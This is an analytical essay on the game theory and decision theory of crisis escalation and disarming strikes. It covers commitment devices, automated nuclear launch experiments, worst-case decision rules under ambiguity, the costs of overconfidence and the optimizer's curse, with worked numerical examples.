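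The planner cannot recover the 11, but it can still fight or back down. This makes sunk costs the most flexible of the three devices. They are also the least useful to a planner that would back down, because they reveal resolve without creating any. In the models that Slantchev compares, leaders who can only sink costs escalate less often than leaders who can tie their hands, so the risk of war is lower.

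One way to threaten a war that nobody would start on purpose is to create a *shared risk* of it. Schelling (1980) called this "the threat that leaves something to chance" in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) retells his illustration of two mountain climbers roped together. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but one can move closer to the edge until the other gives in for fear of an accident.

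In the crisis game, the planner could take a step that creates a 41 percent chance of accidental war if the adversary persists. An adversary with the payoffs in the table would then drop its demand, even knowing that the planner would never choose to fight. In the nuclear version, a 1.2 percent risk is enough. The table compares the planner's choices when there is a 10 percent chance that the adversary will persist whatever the planner does.

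| Planner's choice | Average payoff (war worth −20) | Chance of war | Average payoff (war worth −1,000) | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give up the territory | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| Commit fully | 7.0 | 10% | −91 | 10% |
| Create a shared risk | 8.1 | 4.1% | 7.6 | 0.12% |

In the nuclear version, a small shared risk looks attractive but full commitment would be a terrible choice. This calculation assumes the planner can set the risk precisely, which Slantchev considers implausible. He argues that in 1962 Kennedy didn't realise how much pressure he was putting on Khrushchev, because only Khrushchev knew how many nuclear weapons an American attack might set off. The pressure helped Kennedy, but he had not chosen the risk that produced it. Slantchev also notes that leaders in crises usually try to reduce the shared danger.

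A planner can stop creating a shared risk at any time but cannot undo an accident. During the Berlin blockade of 1948–49, Soviet fighters flew close to Western transport planes to pressure the airlift. One collided with a British plane, and everyone on board died. The British then sent fighter escorts with orders to shoot, and the Soviets stopped the close flights.

### Troops that signal and fight

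Mobilising troops differs from all three devices because it also changes each side's chance of winning. Slantchev (2004), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, argues that mobilisation both sinks costs, because the state pays for it however the crisis ends, and ties hands, because a better chance of victory makes fighting more attractive.

Suppose the territory is worth 40 to the planner. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 40 − 25 = −5, so the planner would back down and lose 2. If it mobilises enough troops to raise its chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent, fighting is worth 0.6 × 40 − 25 = −1, and it will fight. The money spent on mobilising does not affect this choice, because it is gone either way. War has also become less attractive to the adversary. Mobilising makes the threat credible by improving the planner's option to fight, while leaving it free to back down.

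The planner can send the troops home, but it cannot recover everything it lost by mobilising them. India moved more than half a million troops to its border with Pakistan after terrorists attacked its parliament in December 2001, and the crisis lasted nearly a year. Slantchev estimates that the mobilisation cost about £1.1 billion and that 800 soldiers died in accidents.

A half-measure can be more dangerous than either doing nothing or mobilising heavily. In one of Slantchev's examples, a defender values a territory at 0.6 and knows only that its value to the challenger is between 0 and 1. The defender's best choice is to spend 0.25 on mobilising. A challenger that values the territory at less than 0.36 then gives up, and one that values it at 0.55 or more mobilises so heavily that the defender gives up. A challenger with a value in between mobilises and fights, which makes the chance of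 war 19 percent.

If the defender had known that the territory was worth 0.5 to the challenger, it would have spent about 0.37 and the challenger would have given up. Spending 0.25 is not enough to deter the challenger, but it is enough to make backing down unattractive to the defender. By the time the war starts, each side knows the other will fight, but neither wants to back down.

This result is a warning to a planner that escalates in small steps because it assumes a smaller step must be safer. But each side in the model chooses its level of mobilisation only once. A real planner may be able to send more troops or bring some home after seeing the response, which could help it avoid the trap.

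### Retaliation and first strikes

Schelling's argument supports some commitments, but it does not support striking first. A commitment to retaliate has no physical effect unless the adversary attacks, and the planner can usually withdraw it before then. A disarming strike kills people and destroys weapons whether or not the adversary was going to attack. In the crisis game, commitment is useful because the adversary backs down in response, so the planner never has to fight. A planner that strikes at once gives the adversary no chance to back down.

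Some threats are believable without a commitment device. Schelling observed that nobody doubts American troops would defend California, though he had heard Frenchmen doubt that those troops would defend France. Forces that can survive a first strike can likewise deter an attack on the planner's own cities, even if the planner hasn't bound itself in advance to retaliate. Keeping options open weakens a threat more when the planner wants to protect an ally or force a rival to give something up, because the adversary has more reason to think the planner would back down.

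A planner that refuses every commitment may still be worse off, because an adversary that is sure the planner will always hold back can keep demanding more, much as rivals exploited some restrained language models in simulated crises. But commitment works in the game only if the adversary is still free to yield. If the adversary has already bound itself to persist, a planner that knows this should give up the territory and get 0, because committing would bring war and −20. If both sides bind themselves at the same moment, or one fails to notice what the other has done, they will fight a war that neither wanted. Because committing first is an advantage, each side may also hurry to bind itself before the other does.

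Leaders seem reluctant to take this risk. Slantchev cites a study by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who searched past crises for leaders who had deliberately made retreat impossible and found no unambiguous case. The famous examples come mostly from battlefields, as when Hernán Cortés had nine of his twelve ships run aground in Mexico so that his men could not sail home. The lack of clear cases in the study suggests that leaders value their freedom to back down, although it does not prove that they are right to.

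### Leaving the adversary a way out

Xenophon, the Greek soldier and writer, wanted his own men to believe that only victory would save them, but wanted the enemy to think it could easily retreat in any direction. The second half of his advice is useful even to a planner that will not give up its own exit. In the crisis game, an adversary that loses 2 by dropping its demand will drop it if it sees more than a 40 percent chance that the planner will fight. If the planner offers a concession worth 5 to the adversary, dropping the demand is worth 3, and the threshold falls to about 23 percent. If the planner humiliates the adversary so that it would lose 14 by retreating, the threshold rises to 80 percent. Making retreat easier for the adversary can therefore partly substitute for a commitment, without adding to the risk of war.

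Coercive diplomacy is the use of threats and limited pressure to persuade an adversary to stop or undo something without going to war. In *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy*, George, Hall and Simons emphasise that Kennedy wanted to leave Khrushchev a line of retreat during the Cuban missile crisis. Advisers who wanted an air strike doubted that a blockade could put enough pressure on Khrushchev to make him withdraw the missiles. Kennedy thought Khrushchev was rational and would change course if he had enough time and saw that the United States was determined. He demanded only that the missiles leave Cuba, not that Castro fall, and was willing to offer something substantial in return.

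George and colleagues add that nobody knows whether Kennedy would have ordered an air strike if Khrushchev had refused his final demand. Kennedy was moving towards that decision but had not made it when the crisis ended. His threat therefore worked even though he could still have backed down, although Khrushchev's fear of losing control probably helped. This shows that a planner can make a successful threat without first giving up the option to back down, but one case cannot show how often that happens.

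### Letting a machine decide

A government could commit itself more firmly by letting a computer decide whether to launch. The Soviet Union partly did this with a system called Dead Hand. Once an operator switched it on, it monitored Soviet territory for signs of a nuclear explosion. If it detected them and had lost contact with the leadership, it passed launch authority to an officer in a bunker. The system was a standing commitment to retaliate that still left the final choice to a human.

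In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested whether full automation would make a nuclear threat more effective when the aim was conquest. They asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. In the scenario, Vladimir Putin threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon against NATO targets in Europe if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version Putin kept control of the decision, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

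In the first study, 800 members of the public each read about one version of the threat. Those who read about the automated threat thought nuclear use was about 12 percentage points more likely if NATO crossed Putin's line than those who read about the ordinary threat did. They also put the chance of accidental nuclear use 13 points higher. Of those who read about the automated threat, 20 percent strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9 percent of the other group.

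The second study, of about 1,060 people, left out the statement that a computer would make the final decision, because a real system might include a human override. The automated threat was still more credible, but it no longer had a statistically significant effect on support for crossing the line. This result is consistent with the idea that being able to back out weakens a threat, though the difference between the studies could be due to chance.

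The third study used the same wording with 117 members of parliament, who each read both versions. Their support for crossing the line was about nine points lower under the automated threat. Yet they put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 percent in both cases, and their estimates of the risk of an accident did not differ significantly. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters. If the second explanation is right, the automated threat worked partly because it made it easier for the target to back down.

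These results give a planner some reason to fear a rival's automation, but little reason to copy it. Support for crossing Putin's line was still 42 to 47 percent in the first study. Survey opinion does not predict what a government would do, but in the nuclear version of the crisis game, full commitment makes sense only if the chance of defiance is below about 1 percent. A gain of nine or twelve points is far too small if the adversary may still defy the threat and nobody can stop the launch.

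Respondents in the experiments knew that the automated system was on, but a real adversary would have reason to doubt it, because a government could announce such a system and secretly keep an override. To convince the adversary, the government might have to give up the override and the protection it offers against a false alarm.

Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend such systems. In the earlier version of their study, they found that an automated nuclear threat made the public more supportive of military spending and less supportive of nuclear disarmament than did a vague threat that did not explicitly mention nuclear weapons. A planner that won one crisis this way could face a better-armed adversary in the next.

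## What if the planner does not trust its own model?

A planner that distrusts its own model has a reason to hold back if its doubts are mainly about what a strike would do, but it can have a reason to strike if they are mainly about the danger of waiting. So far, the planner in the strike example has had exact figures, such as a 92 percent chance of success. No state has ever tried to disarm a nuclear-armed adversary by force, so a real planner would have to estimate such a figure from tests, simulations and judgment, all of which it might reasonably doubt.

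### Risk, ambiguity and missing possibilities

A planner faces *risk* when it knows the probabilities, as a gambler does at roulette. It faces *ambiguity* when it cannot settle on one set of probabilities. Economists also call ambiguity Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from risk in 1921. A possibility is *missing* when the planner's model leaves it out, so the planner does not give it even a low probability.

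Ellsberg illustrated the difference between risk and ambiguity in 1961 with two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on the urn with known proportions, whether they are betting on red or black. No single estimate of what is in the other urn can explain this, because anyone who thought the chance of drawing red from it was below 50% would have to think the chance of drawing black was above 50%.

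Nuclear crises are rare. Chevalier-Roignant, Trigeorgis and colleagues point out in *Real options under ambiguity with rare events* that statistical models of rare events are prone to error, so several models may fit the same evidence. A planner that estimates a 92 percent chance of success might have evidence that is consistent with anything from 85 to 97 percent.

### Judging an action by its worst case

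One way to choose under ambiguity is to judge each action by the least favourable of the plausible probabilities and take the action that does best on that test. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave this rule its standard form in 1989. If Q is the set of probabilities the planner finds plausible, then:

worst-case value of an action = the lowest average payoff the action has under any q in Q

Under the rule, the planner assumes that a strike's chance of success is at the bottom of the plausible range, which is different from assuming that the strike will fail.

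Suppose p lies between 0.85 and 0.97 in the strike example, and the adversary will not attack first. The worst case for both actions is p = 0.85. Striking now is then worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, and waiting to learn the truth is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.5 = 8.0. With p fixed at 0.92, the values were 1.2 and 8.7. Ambiguity therefore lowers the value of striking by 7.7 but the value of waiting by only 0.7, because a planner that waits will not launch a strike it has learned would fail.

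This kind of doubt can justify restraint even if the planner will never learn anything more. A planner that was sure of its 92 percent and expected no news did better to strike, for an average gain of 1.2. Under the worst-case rule, a planner that thinks the figure could be as low as 85 percent does better never to strike, because striking at 85 percent would lose an average of 6.5 and never striking yields 0. The same is true whenever the lowest figure it considers possible is below about 90.9 percent.

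### Risk raises the value of an opportunity and ambiguity lowers it

In standard investment theory, an opportunity becomes more valuable as the future becomes more uncertain, because the investor can take the good outcomes and refuse the bad ones. *Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty* (Nishimura and Ozaki, 2002) shows that this is true of risk but not of ambiguity. It models a firm that owns a patent and must decide when to build a factory with no other use.

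Suppose the factory costs 100 and earns 20 in its first year. In the second year it earns 150 in a boom and 50 in a slump, with even odds, and there is no interest. Building now is worth 20 − 100 + 100 = 20 on average. A firm that waits a year will build only in a boom, so waiting is worth 0.5 × (150 − 100) = 25. The table shows what happens if the profits are more spread out, or if the firm thinks the chance of a boom could be from 40 to 60 percent and judges by the worst case.

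| | Build now | Wait a year | Advantage of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profits of 150 or 50, even odds | 20 | 25 | 5 |
| More risk: profits of 170 or 30, even odds | 20 | 35 | 15 |
| Ambiguity: profits of 150 or 50, boom 40–60% likely | 10 | 20 | 10 |

More risk raises the patent's value from 25 to 35, while ambiguity lowers it to 20, but both make waiting more attractive relative to building. Ambiguity does so because it lowers the value of the factory more than that of the unused patent. A firm that has waited can avoid a slump by not building, an option it loses once it has built.

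Nishimura and Ozaki prove the same result for profits that fluctuate continuously, with average growth rate μ and volatility σ. The firm considers growth rates as low as μ − κσ, where κ measures the ambiguity, and uses that lowest rate to value everything.

A planner that distrusts its model should value its prospects less, including its prospects if it waits. In this model it should still wait, but only because the value of striking falls even more. This contradicts the simple claim that a planner's options are worth more when it knows less.

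### Doubts about acting and doubts about waiting

Ambiguity can also hasten an irreversible step. In an example from Miao and Wang's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Option Exercise* (2004), an investor can pay 145 for a project whose value rises or falls by half each period. The investor values a payoff next period at only a fifth of the same payoff today. The project's value has risen once, from 100 to 150, so investing now would bring a profit of 5. If the value rises again, to 225, investing then would bring a profit of 80.

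With even odds of another rise, waiting is worth 0.5 × 0.2 × 80 = 8, which is more than the 5 from acting now, so the investor waits. If the chance of another rise could be as low as one in four, waiting is worth only 0.25 × 0.2 × 80 = 4 in the worst case, so the investor acts now. The payoff from acting now is known exactly, so only the value of waiting is ambiguous.

The effect can reverse if the project brings a stream of uncertain profits, because the investor is then also unsure what acting will bring. In the case Miao and Wang solve, doubts about acting outweigh doubts about waiting, and the investor delays. Their distinction reconciles two results of Nishimura and Ozaki that had seemed to conflict: ambiguity delays investment but makes an unemployed worker accept a job sooner. The worker knows the wage on offer but not what further searching will bring, whereas a firm does not know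 what its factory will earn.

Very strong ambiguity can eliminate the value of waiting. When Miao and Wang's investor has no idea of the true probabilities, it acts as if it had ignored option value from the start. Chevalier-Roignant and colleagues find that a high degree of ambiguity may also reduce the value of waiting for a firm, although rare events usually make it wait longer. A planner that trusts nothing in its model cannot count on learning more by waiting, because that expectation also comes from the model.

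Miao and Wang apply the same reasoning to a firm deciding whether to close. The firm closes sooner if it is unsure about future profits, and later if it is unsure about what it could get elsewhere. A government considering a settlement is in a similar position, since a concession can be as hard to reverse as an attack. It may settle if it is unsure where the crisis is heading, but hold out if it is unsure whether the adversary will keep its word.

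Unlike a worker who accepts a wage offer, a planner who orders a strike seldom learns all the results at once. *The Impact of Operational Delay on Irreversible Investment under Knightian Uncertainty* (Delaney, 2022) studies projects that pay a single sum some time after the investor commits to them. With the parameters Delaney uses for illustration, an investor who knows the odds and is paid immediately should wait until a project costing 100 is worth about 235. Ambiguity of κ = 1 alone lowers that threshold to about 116. A lag of ten periods alone lowers it from 235 to about 86, because the project is expected to grow in the meantime. But ambiguity and the lag together raise it to about 315, because the investor will still be in doubt long after committing.

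A planner may know within hours which missiles it has destroyed, but may not find out for years whether the attack has made the adversary rearm. Delaney's result suggests that doubt about such delayed effects is a reason to hold back, even if the immediate military effect is fairly certain.

### The strike example with two doubts

A planner in a crisis is usually also unsure how dangerous it is to wait. *A Solvable Two-dimensional Optimal Stopping Problem in the Presence of Ambiguity*, a 2019 paper on timing, explains that ambiguity tends to shrink the range of conditions in which waiting is best, but that the effect is less simple with two sources of uncertainty.

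In the strike example, let h again be the chance that the adversary attacks during the period of waiting, at a loss of 100 to the planner. If p may be as low as 0.85 and h may be as high as 5 percent, the worst case for waiting is:

0.95 × 8.5 − 0.05 × 100 − 0.5 = **2.6**

This is better than the −6.5 from striking, so the planner waits. If h may be as high as 15 percent, the worst case for waiting becomes:

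0.85 × 8.5 − 0.15 × 100 − 0.5 = **−8.3**

Under the same cautious rule, the planner should now strike. Resolving never to strike would not help, because the adversary could still attack, and that choice would be worth −15 in the worst case. The recommended choice changes when the highest plausible h passes about 13.4 percent.

The table separates the two doubts.

| What the planner believes | Striking, worst case | Waiting, worst case | Choice |
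|---|---|---|---|
| p is 92%, h is 4% | 1.2 | 4.3 | Wait |
| p is 92%, h is between 0 and 8% | 1.2 | −0.04 | Strike |
| p is 92%, h is 8% | 1.2 | −0.04 | Strike |
| p is between 85 and 97%, h is 8% | −6.5 | −0.7 | Wait |
| p is between 85 and 97%, h is at most 5% | −6.5 | 2.6 | Wait |
| p is between 85 and 97%, h is at most 15% | −6.5 | −8.3 | Strike |

In the top two rows, doubt about h makes the planner strike instead of wait, even though 4 percent is the middle of its new range. In the next two, doubt about p makes the planner wait instead of strike. Miao and Wang describe this pattern.

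The worst-case rule is also easy to exploit. An adviser who wants a strike only has to persuade the planner that a 14 percent chance of an enemy attack can't be ruled out, and that claim is hard to disprove during a crisis. An adviser who opposes a strike can do the same with p.

Milder rules are less sensitive to the ends of the range. *Optimal Stopping under Model Ambiguity* (2019) uses a weighted average of the worst and best cases, which becomes the worst-case rule when the worst case has all the weight. Suppose h could be anywhere from 0 to 15 percent. The best case is 6.7 for striking and 9.2 for waiting, so the planner should wait if it gives the worst case less than about 58 percent of the weight. *Optimal stopping and divestment timing under scenario ambiguity and learning* (2024) instead weights each model by its plausibility, then penalises actions that do badly under some of them.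 The planner still has to choose the weights or the penalty, and that choice may determine the answer.

### Can learning cure the doubt?

The planner might narrow its range of probabilities by gathering evidence, but a planner that judges by the worst case may not stop at the right time. Auster, Che and Mierendorff (2022), in *Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping*, study someone who can search for evidence before taking one of two irreversible actions, such as the head of a biotech company looking for proof that a drug works. Proof will turn up eventually if the drug works, and never if it doesn't. Searching is expensive, so someone with a single set of probabilities gives up after a long enough run without results.

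An executive who judges by the worst case mainly fears, at first, that the drug does not work and the search is a waste. After a long search with no results, the greater fear is that the drug does work and the search has been unlucky, so the executive keeps going past the planned stopping point. An executive who foresees this may stop much too early to avoid getting stuck. Auster and colleagues find that modest ambiguity tends to produce prolonged indecision and that strong ambiguity may produce premature decisions.

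Only the indecision appears in the strike example. Suppose the planner is looking for hidden missiles. Each period's search has a 50 percent chance of finding them if they exist, and each period lowers the payoff by 0.5. The planner should strike once it is at least 99 percent sure that there are none. That takes four fruitless searches if it starts at 92 percent and five if it starts at 85 percent. A worst-case planner behaves as if it had started at 85 percent, so it searches for one period longer.

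The planner never rushes, because an adversary that cannot retaliate is never worse for it than one that can, so its worst case stays the same. This could change if only vulnerable adversaries, those that cannot retaliate, were likely to attack first. Facing a vulnerable adversary would then be better for a planner about to strike, but worse for a planner that waited if the adversary had more than about a 9 percent chance of attacking. The planner's worst case would then depend on what it was about to do, which is the condition for the hasty decisions that Auster and colleagues describe.

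Strong ambiguity can also make a planner refuse to learn at all. *Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency* (2017) examines a choice between a bet with known odds and one with unknown odds. More ambiguity makes the decision maker spend longer learning up to a point, but beyond that they take the known bet at once. So it matters which option a planner considers familiar. Officers with a well-rehearsed war plan might think they understand a strike better than an open-ended standoff, even if the plan barely covers what happens afterwards.

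People do not always behave as the worst-case rule predicts. Della Seta, Gryglewicz and Kort (2013), in *Willingness to Wait Under Risk and Ambiguity*, tested the rule in a laboratory experiment. Students at Tilburg University could invest €10 in a project whose value started at €9.80 and grew by about 3 percent a second. The opportunity could vanish at any moment, at a rate of either 5 or 10 percent a second. One group knew that the two rates were equally likely, while another did not know the odds.

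The theory predicts that people who dislike ambiguity will invest sooner if they don't know the odds, because they fear losing the opportunity. In the experiment, the group that didn't know the odds waited longer. On average, they invested when the project was worth about €15.10, compared with €13.60 for the group that knew the odds. Della Seta and colleagues conclude that an aversion to ambiguity seen in simple bets may not carry over to decisions about timing. Each of these groups had fewer than 20 students and little money was at stake, so the experiment is weak evidence about heads of government. But it suggests that uncertainty about when an opportunity will close need not make people rush.

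### When a rival may move first

Doubt about the model can weaken the race to invest first. Hellmann and Thijssen (2018), in *Fear of the Market or Fear of the Competitor?*, model two firms that can enter a market where the first to invest has an advantage. A firm that judges by the worst case fears slow growth, because it would earn less. If it moves first, it may also fear fast growth, because that would bring its rival in sooner. These fears reduce the value of being first, so the firm feels less pressure to invest before its rival.

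A firm's doubts about its model may benefit a rival that has none. When neither firm faces ambiguity, the firm with lower costs always moves first. Using an earlier version of the model, Hellmann and Thijssen (2015) found in *Ambiguity in a Real Option Game* that a firm with higher costs could move first if only its competitor faced ambiguity. By analogy, two governments may hold back if both doubt what would follow a first strike, but a government that doubts its model is still in danger from an adversary without such doubts.

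The race to move first can also keep the planner from learning whether its model is right. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (2022) finds that rivals who start out fairly optimistic gather less information and take the risky action sooner when they fear that the other will move first. A planner that already expects its strike to work is therefore the most likely to skip reconnaissance.

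### Options that do tolerably well in many models

The worst-case rule covers only the models the planner has thought of. Nishimura and Ozaki assume that all the firm's candidate models agree on which events are impossible, so if one model rules out an outcome, they all do. In 1962, American planners could have judged an invasion of Cuba by the worst of their casualty estimates and still left out the Soviet tactical nuclear warheads.

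A missing outcome can matter even if it is very unlikely. If a strike has a 1 in 800 chance of setting off something that no model includes, and the loss would be 1,000, the average loss of 1.25 more than cancels the average gain of 1.2. Waiting may have hidden dangers too, and the planner can't calculate which are greater. But a planner that discovers an omission while it is waiting can usually still change its plan, unless the surprise is itself an attack.

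*Robust decision-making* is a method for choosing when people do not know, or cannot agree on, how actions lead to outcomes. Researchers associated with the RAND Corporation developed it, and analysts have used it mostly for slow problems such as water supply and climate policy. They start with a proposed action, test it in a large number of simulated futures, and look for the conditions in which it fails. They then change the proposal to deal with those failures and test it again. In conventional analysis, they would instead start with a forecast and look for the best action if the forecast is right.

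One test of robustness is regret, which is how much worse an action does in a given model than the best action for that model. The table shows the value of waiting minus the value of striking in twelve versions of the strike example.

| Chance of success | h = 0 | h = 5% | h = 10% | h = 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | +14.5 | +9.1 | +3.7 | −1.8 |
| 92% | +7.5 | +2.0 | −3.4 | −8.9 |
| 97% | +2.5 | −3.0 | −8.5 | −14.0 |

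Waiting is better in six of the models and striking in the other six. The greatest regret is 14.5 for striking and 14.0 for waiting, so this test narrowly favours waiting. The worst-case rule favoured striking over the same range, and neither action is robust when two reasonable rules disagree by so little.

The table also shows that waiting fails when h is high, so the planner can look for a way to wait that lowers h. Suppose pulling its strike forces back where the adversary can see them lowers the payoff from waiting by a further 1.5 but cuts h by two-thirds. Waiting is now better than striking in nine of the twelve models and never worse by more than 4.5. Its worst-case value is 1.1, compared with −6.5 for striking, so the two rules now agree. The planner had to add this option itself, because the rules only compare the options they are given.

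The method is less useful if the planner really has only two options or no time to test others. It also cannot show outcomes that nobody built into the simulations. Analysts sometimes define robustness as keeping options open, and then finding that waiting is robust adds nothing to the argument for waiting.

An AI planner trained in simulation would have the same weakness. *Research on Optimal Control Problem Based on Reinforcement Learning under Knightian Uncertainty* (2025) argues that if a system trained by trial and error ignores ambiguity, it will predict its environment and rewards less accurately and so make less robust decisions. Training the planner on a range of models would help with ambiguity, but would not prepare it for a possibility missing from all of them.

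### Which doubts support restraint?

Doubt about whether a strike would work, or about what would follow years later, supports restraint. This holds even when the planner expects to learn nothing, provided that holding back is reasonably safe. The chance that the model omits some possibilities also favours reversible steps, as long as the planner would survive the surprise and have time to respond. Doubt about whether the adversary intends to attack, or about how well the planner's own forces would survive, weighs against restraint. A planner with these doubts has more reason to protect its forces or reassure the adversary than to simply wait.

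A planner cannot decide whether to escalate just by doubting its whole model. It has to ask how much worse each action could turn out than it expects. In most crises the answer probably favours restraint because, as Quiggin argued, the results of a war are harder to foresee than those of waiting. The exception is a crisis in which the planner cannot rule out a substantial chance of an imminent attack. All of these rules also require the planner to know it is in doubt, so a planner that is sure of its 92 percent figure will never use them.

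## How much caution survives overconfidence?

A planner that is almost certain its strike will work shows little caution, because it acts on the option value it perceives, which may be far below the true value. But when waiting is safe, even a small doubt is enough to make it wait.

In the strike example, a planner that expects to learn the truth should wait if the chance of success is below 99.5 percent. Suppose it believes the chance is 99.6 percent, but strikes like this one would succeed only 92 percent of the time.

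| | What the planner believes (99.6%) | The truth (92%) |
|---|---|---|
| Striking now | 9.56 | 1.2 |
| Waiting | 9.46 | 8.7 |
| Quasi-option value | 0.4 | 8.0 |

The planner strikes immediately to gain what it thinks is an extra 0.1, and gives up 7.5. Its arithmetic is correct, but at these levels of confidence quasi-option value is 100 times the chance of failure, so a planner that underestimates the chance of failure by a factor of 20 underestimates the value of learning by the same factor. Knowing the theory of option value would not help it, and any restraint would have to come from something other than its own estimate.

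### Small errors near certainty

A planner that raises its estimate of the chance of success from 60 to 80 percent still waits. Raising the estimate from 99.2 to 99.6 percent halves the perceived chance of failure and leads the planner to strike, even though advisers might not bother to argue over a difference of 0.4 percentage points.

The harm depends on how far the estimate is from the truth. If the real chance is 99.4 percent, a planner that strikes loses only 0.1 compared with waiting. The dangerous planner is one that estimates 99.6 percent in many different situations and is badly wrong in some of them. Suppose its model is sound 85 percent of the time, when its strikes succeed 99.6 percent of the time, and worthless the other 15 percent, when they succeed half the time. Overall, its strikes succeed about 92 percent of the time.

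By the same reasoning, the planner will wait if it allows for even slightly more than a 1 in 500 chance that its model is worthless, because its estimate then falls below 99.5 percent.

A good record does little to justify near certainty. A planner that is right 92 percent of the time still has a 43 percent chance of being right ten times in a row. The record would also have to come from other questions, which are probably easier than whether a disarming strike would work.

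Underconfidence does much less harm than overconfidence when waiting is safe and reveals whether the strike will work. A planner that puts its chance of success at 92 percent when the true chance is 99.9 percent will wait, for an expected payoff of 9.49 instead of 9.89. Its loss can't exceed the 0.5 it gives up by waiting, because it still strikes once it learns that the strike will work. An overconfident planner can lose far more, since striking at once when the true chance is 50 percent yields 49.5 less than waiting.

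This advantage disappears if the planner will learn nothing. A planner that underestimates its 99 percent chance of success as 90 percent will then never strike, and gives up an average gain of 8.9. Underconfidence is also harmful when the adversary may attack first. If the chance of such an attack is 5 percent, a planner that underestimates its 99 percent chance of success as 92 percent will wait and lose 5.0.

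### Success, news and danger

The planner can misjudge its chance of success, how much it still has to learn, and how dangerous it is to wait. The table shows an overestimate and an underestimate of each. Except where noted, the chance of success is 92 percent, waiting is safe and reveals the truth, and the planner knows this.

| The planner's error | Its belief | The truth | Its choice | What that is worth | The better choice |
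|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrates success | 99.6% | 92% | Strike | 1.2 | Wait: 8.7 |
| Underrates success | 92% | 99.9% | Wait | 9.49 | Strike: 9.89 |
| Underrates the news | Report is right 55% of the time | Right 90% | Strike | 1.2 | Wait: 6.98 |
| Overrates the news | Will learn the truth | Will learn nothing | Wait | 0.7 | Strike: 1.2 |
| Overrates the danger | 10% chance of attack | 5% | Strike | 1.2 | Wait: 3.2 |
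| Underrates the danger | 2% chance of attack | 15% | Wait | −7.7 | Strike: 1.2 |

Overrating its chance of success pushes a planner towards striking, whatever else it believes. If it underrates how much it has left to learn, it is more inclined to decide now, striking if it puts its chance of success above 90.9 percent and giving up on striking if it puts it lower. Wrongly giving up is easier to correct than wrongly striking, because a planner that has held fire can still change its mind if unexpected news arrives.

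A planner who misjudges the danger of waiting can err toward escalating or toward waiting, and the worst error in the table is underestimating that danger. Overconfidence does not always lead to escalation, because a planner can be too sure of peace as well as of victory.

These errors can also make one another worse. Suppose the planner that puts its chance of success at 99.6 percent has to wait anyway, and receives a warning from a source that is right 90 percent of the time. It lowers its estimate only to 96.5 percent, still expects to gain 6.2 by striking, and strikes. A planner that started at the true 92 percent would have held fire after the same warning. An overconfident planner may therefore underrate the news because it overrates its chance of success. If waiting brings only a report of this quality, the planner strikes at once when it is more than about 98.4 percent sure of success,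 so less overconfidence is enough to make it give up waiting.

### Picking the best-looking plan

A planner can become overconfident even if its estimates are right on average. Military staffs usually compare many plans, and the plan that looks best is likely one they have overrated. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006.

Suppose there are n plans with true values μ₁ to μₙ, and the planner makes an estimate V of each. The estimates are unbiased, which means that the errors in each one average out to zero. The planner chooses the plan with the highest estimate, which we can call plan a, although plan b may really be the best. Then V for plan a is at least as high as V for plan b, while μ for plan a is no higher than μ for plan b. It follows that:

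V(a) − μ(a) ≥ V(b) − μ(b)

The right side averages zero, because which plan is really best does not depend on the errors. The left side, which is how much the planner has overrated the plan it chose, must therefore average zero or more.

The curse grows with the number of plans and the size of the errors. With three plans of equal value and independent, normally distributed errors, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by 0.85 standard deviations on average. With ten plans the excess is 1.54, according to figures from Smith and Winkler that Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*. With 100 plans it is about 2.5.

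Suppose a staff draws up 100 strike plans, each with a true value of 0, and the errors in its estimates of their value have a standard deviation of 2. The best-looking plan will appear to be worth about 5. In the strike example, a value of 0 means a 90.9 percent chance of success and a value of 5 means about 95.5 percent. If the true chance were 92 percent for every plan and the errors had a standard deviation of three percentage points, the best-looking of the 100 would appear to have about a 99.5 percent chance. This treats the errors as normal, which is only roughly right so close to 100 percent. Choosing the best-looking plan from so many could then be enough by itself to make the planner stop waiting.

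Software that turns intelligence into options within seconds could make this worse by producing more plans. Going from ten plans to 100 raises the best plan's apparent value from about 3 to about 5, even if none of the new plans is any better.

The curse makes the planner too optimistic about the plan it has chosen, but the choice may still be sound, as Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026). If the planner is equally unsure about every plan, the one that looks best is still the best bet. The choice goes wrong when the planner compares that plan with an alternative it understands better. For example, it might reject a settlement worth 3 for a strike that looks worth 5 but is worth 0.

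A reader of *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, a blog post about Smith and Winkler's work, gives an example with boxes of gold coins. One box is accurately labeled 50. Nine others hold 45 coins each, but their labels can be wrong by up to 19. One of those is labeled 60, so anyone who trusts the labels takes it and gets five fewer coins than the accurately labeled box holds. Waiting could be similarly disadvantaged if a staff compares one version of it with a hundred versions of a strike.

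The optimizer's curse is weaker when plans differ in true value, because the best one is more likely to stand out. If three plans are each one standard deviation apart, the planner picks the right one 73 percent of the time. Smith and Winkler first reported that the planner would overrate its choice by 0.22 standard deviations on average, but their 2007 correction raised this to 0.54, so the protection is weaker than it first appeared.

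Shared errors in the estimates also weaken the curse. Suppose two plans are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, the planner has a 75 percent chance of choosing a plan whose estimate is too high, because this happens whenever at least one estimate is too high. If both estimates are always wrong in the same direction, the chance is only 50 percent, and the chosen plan's estimate is right on average.

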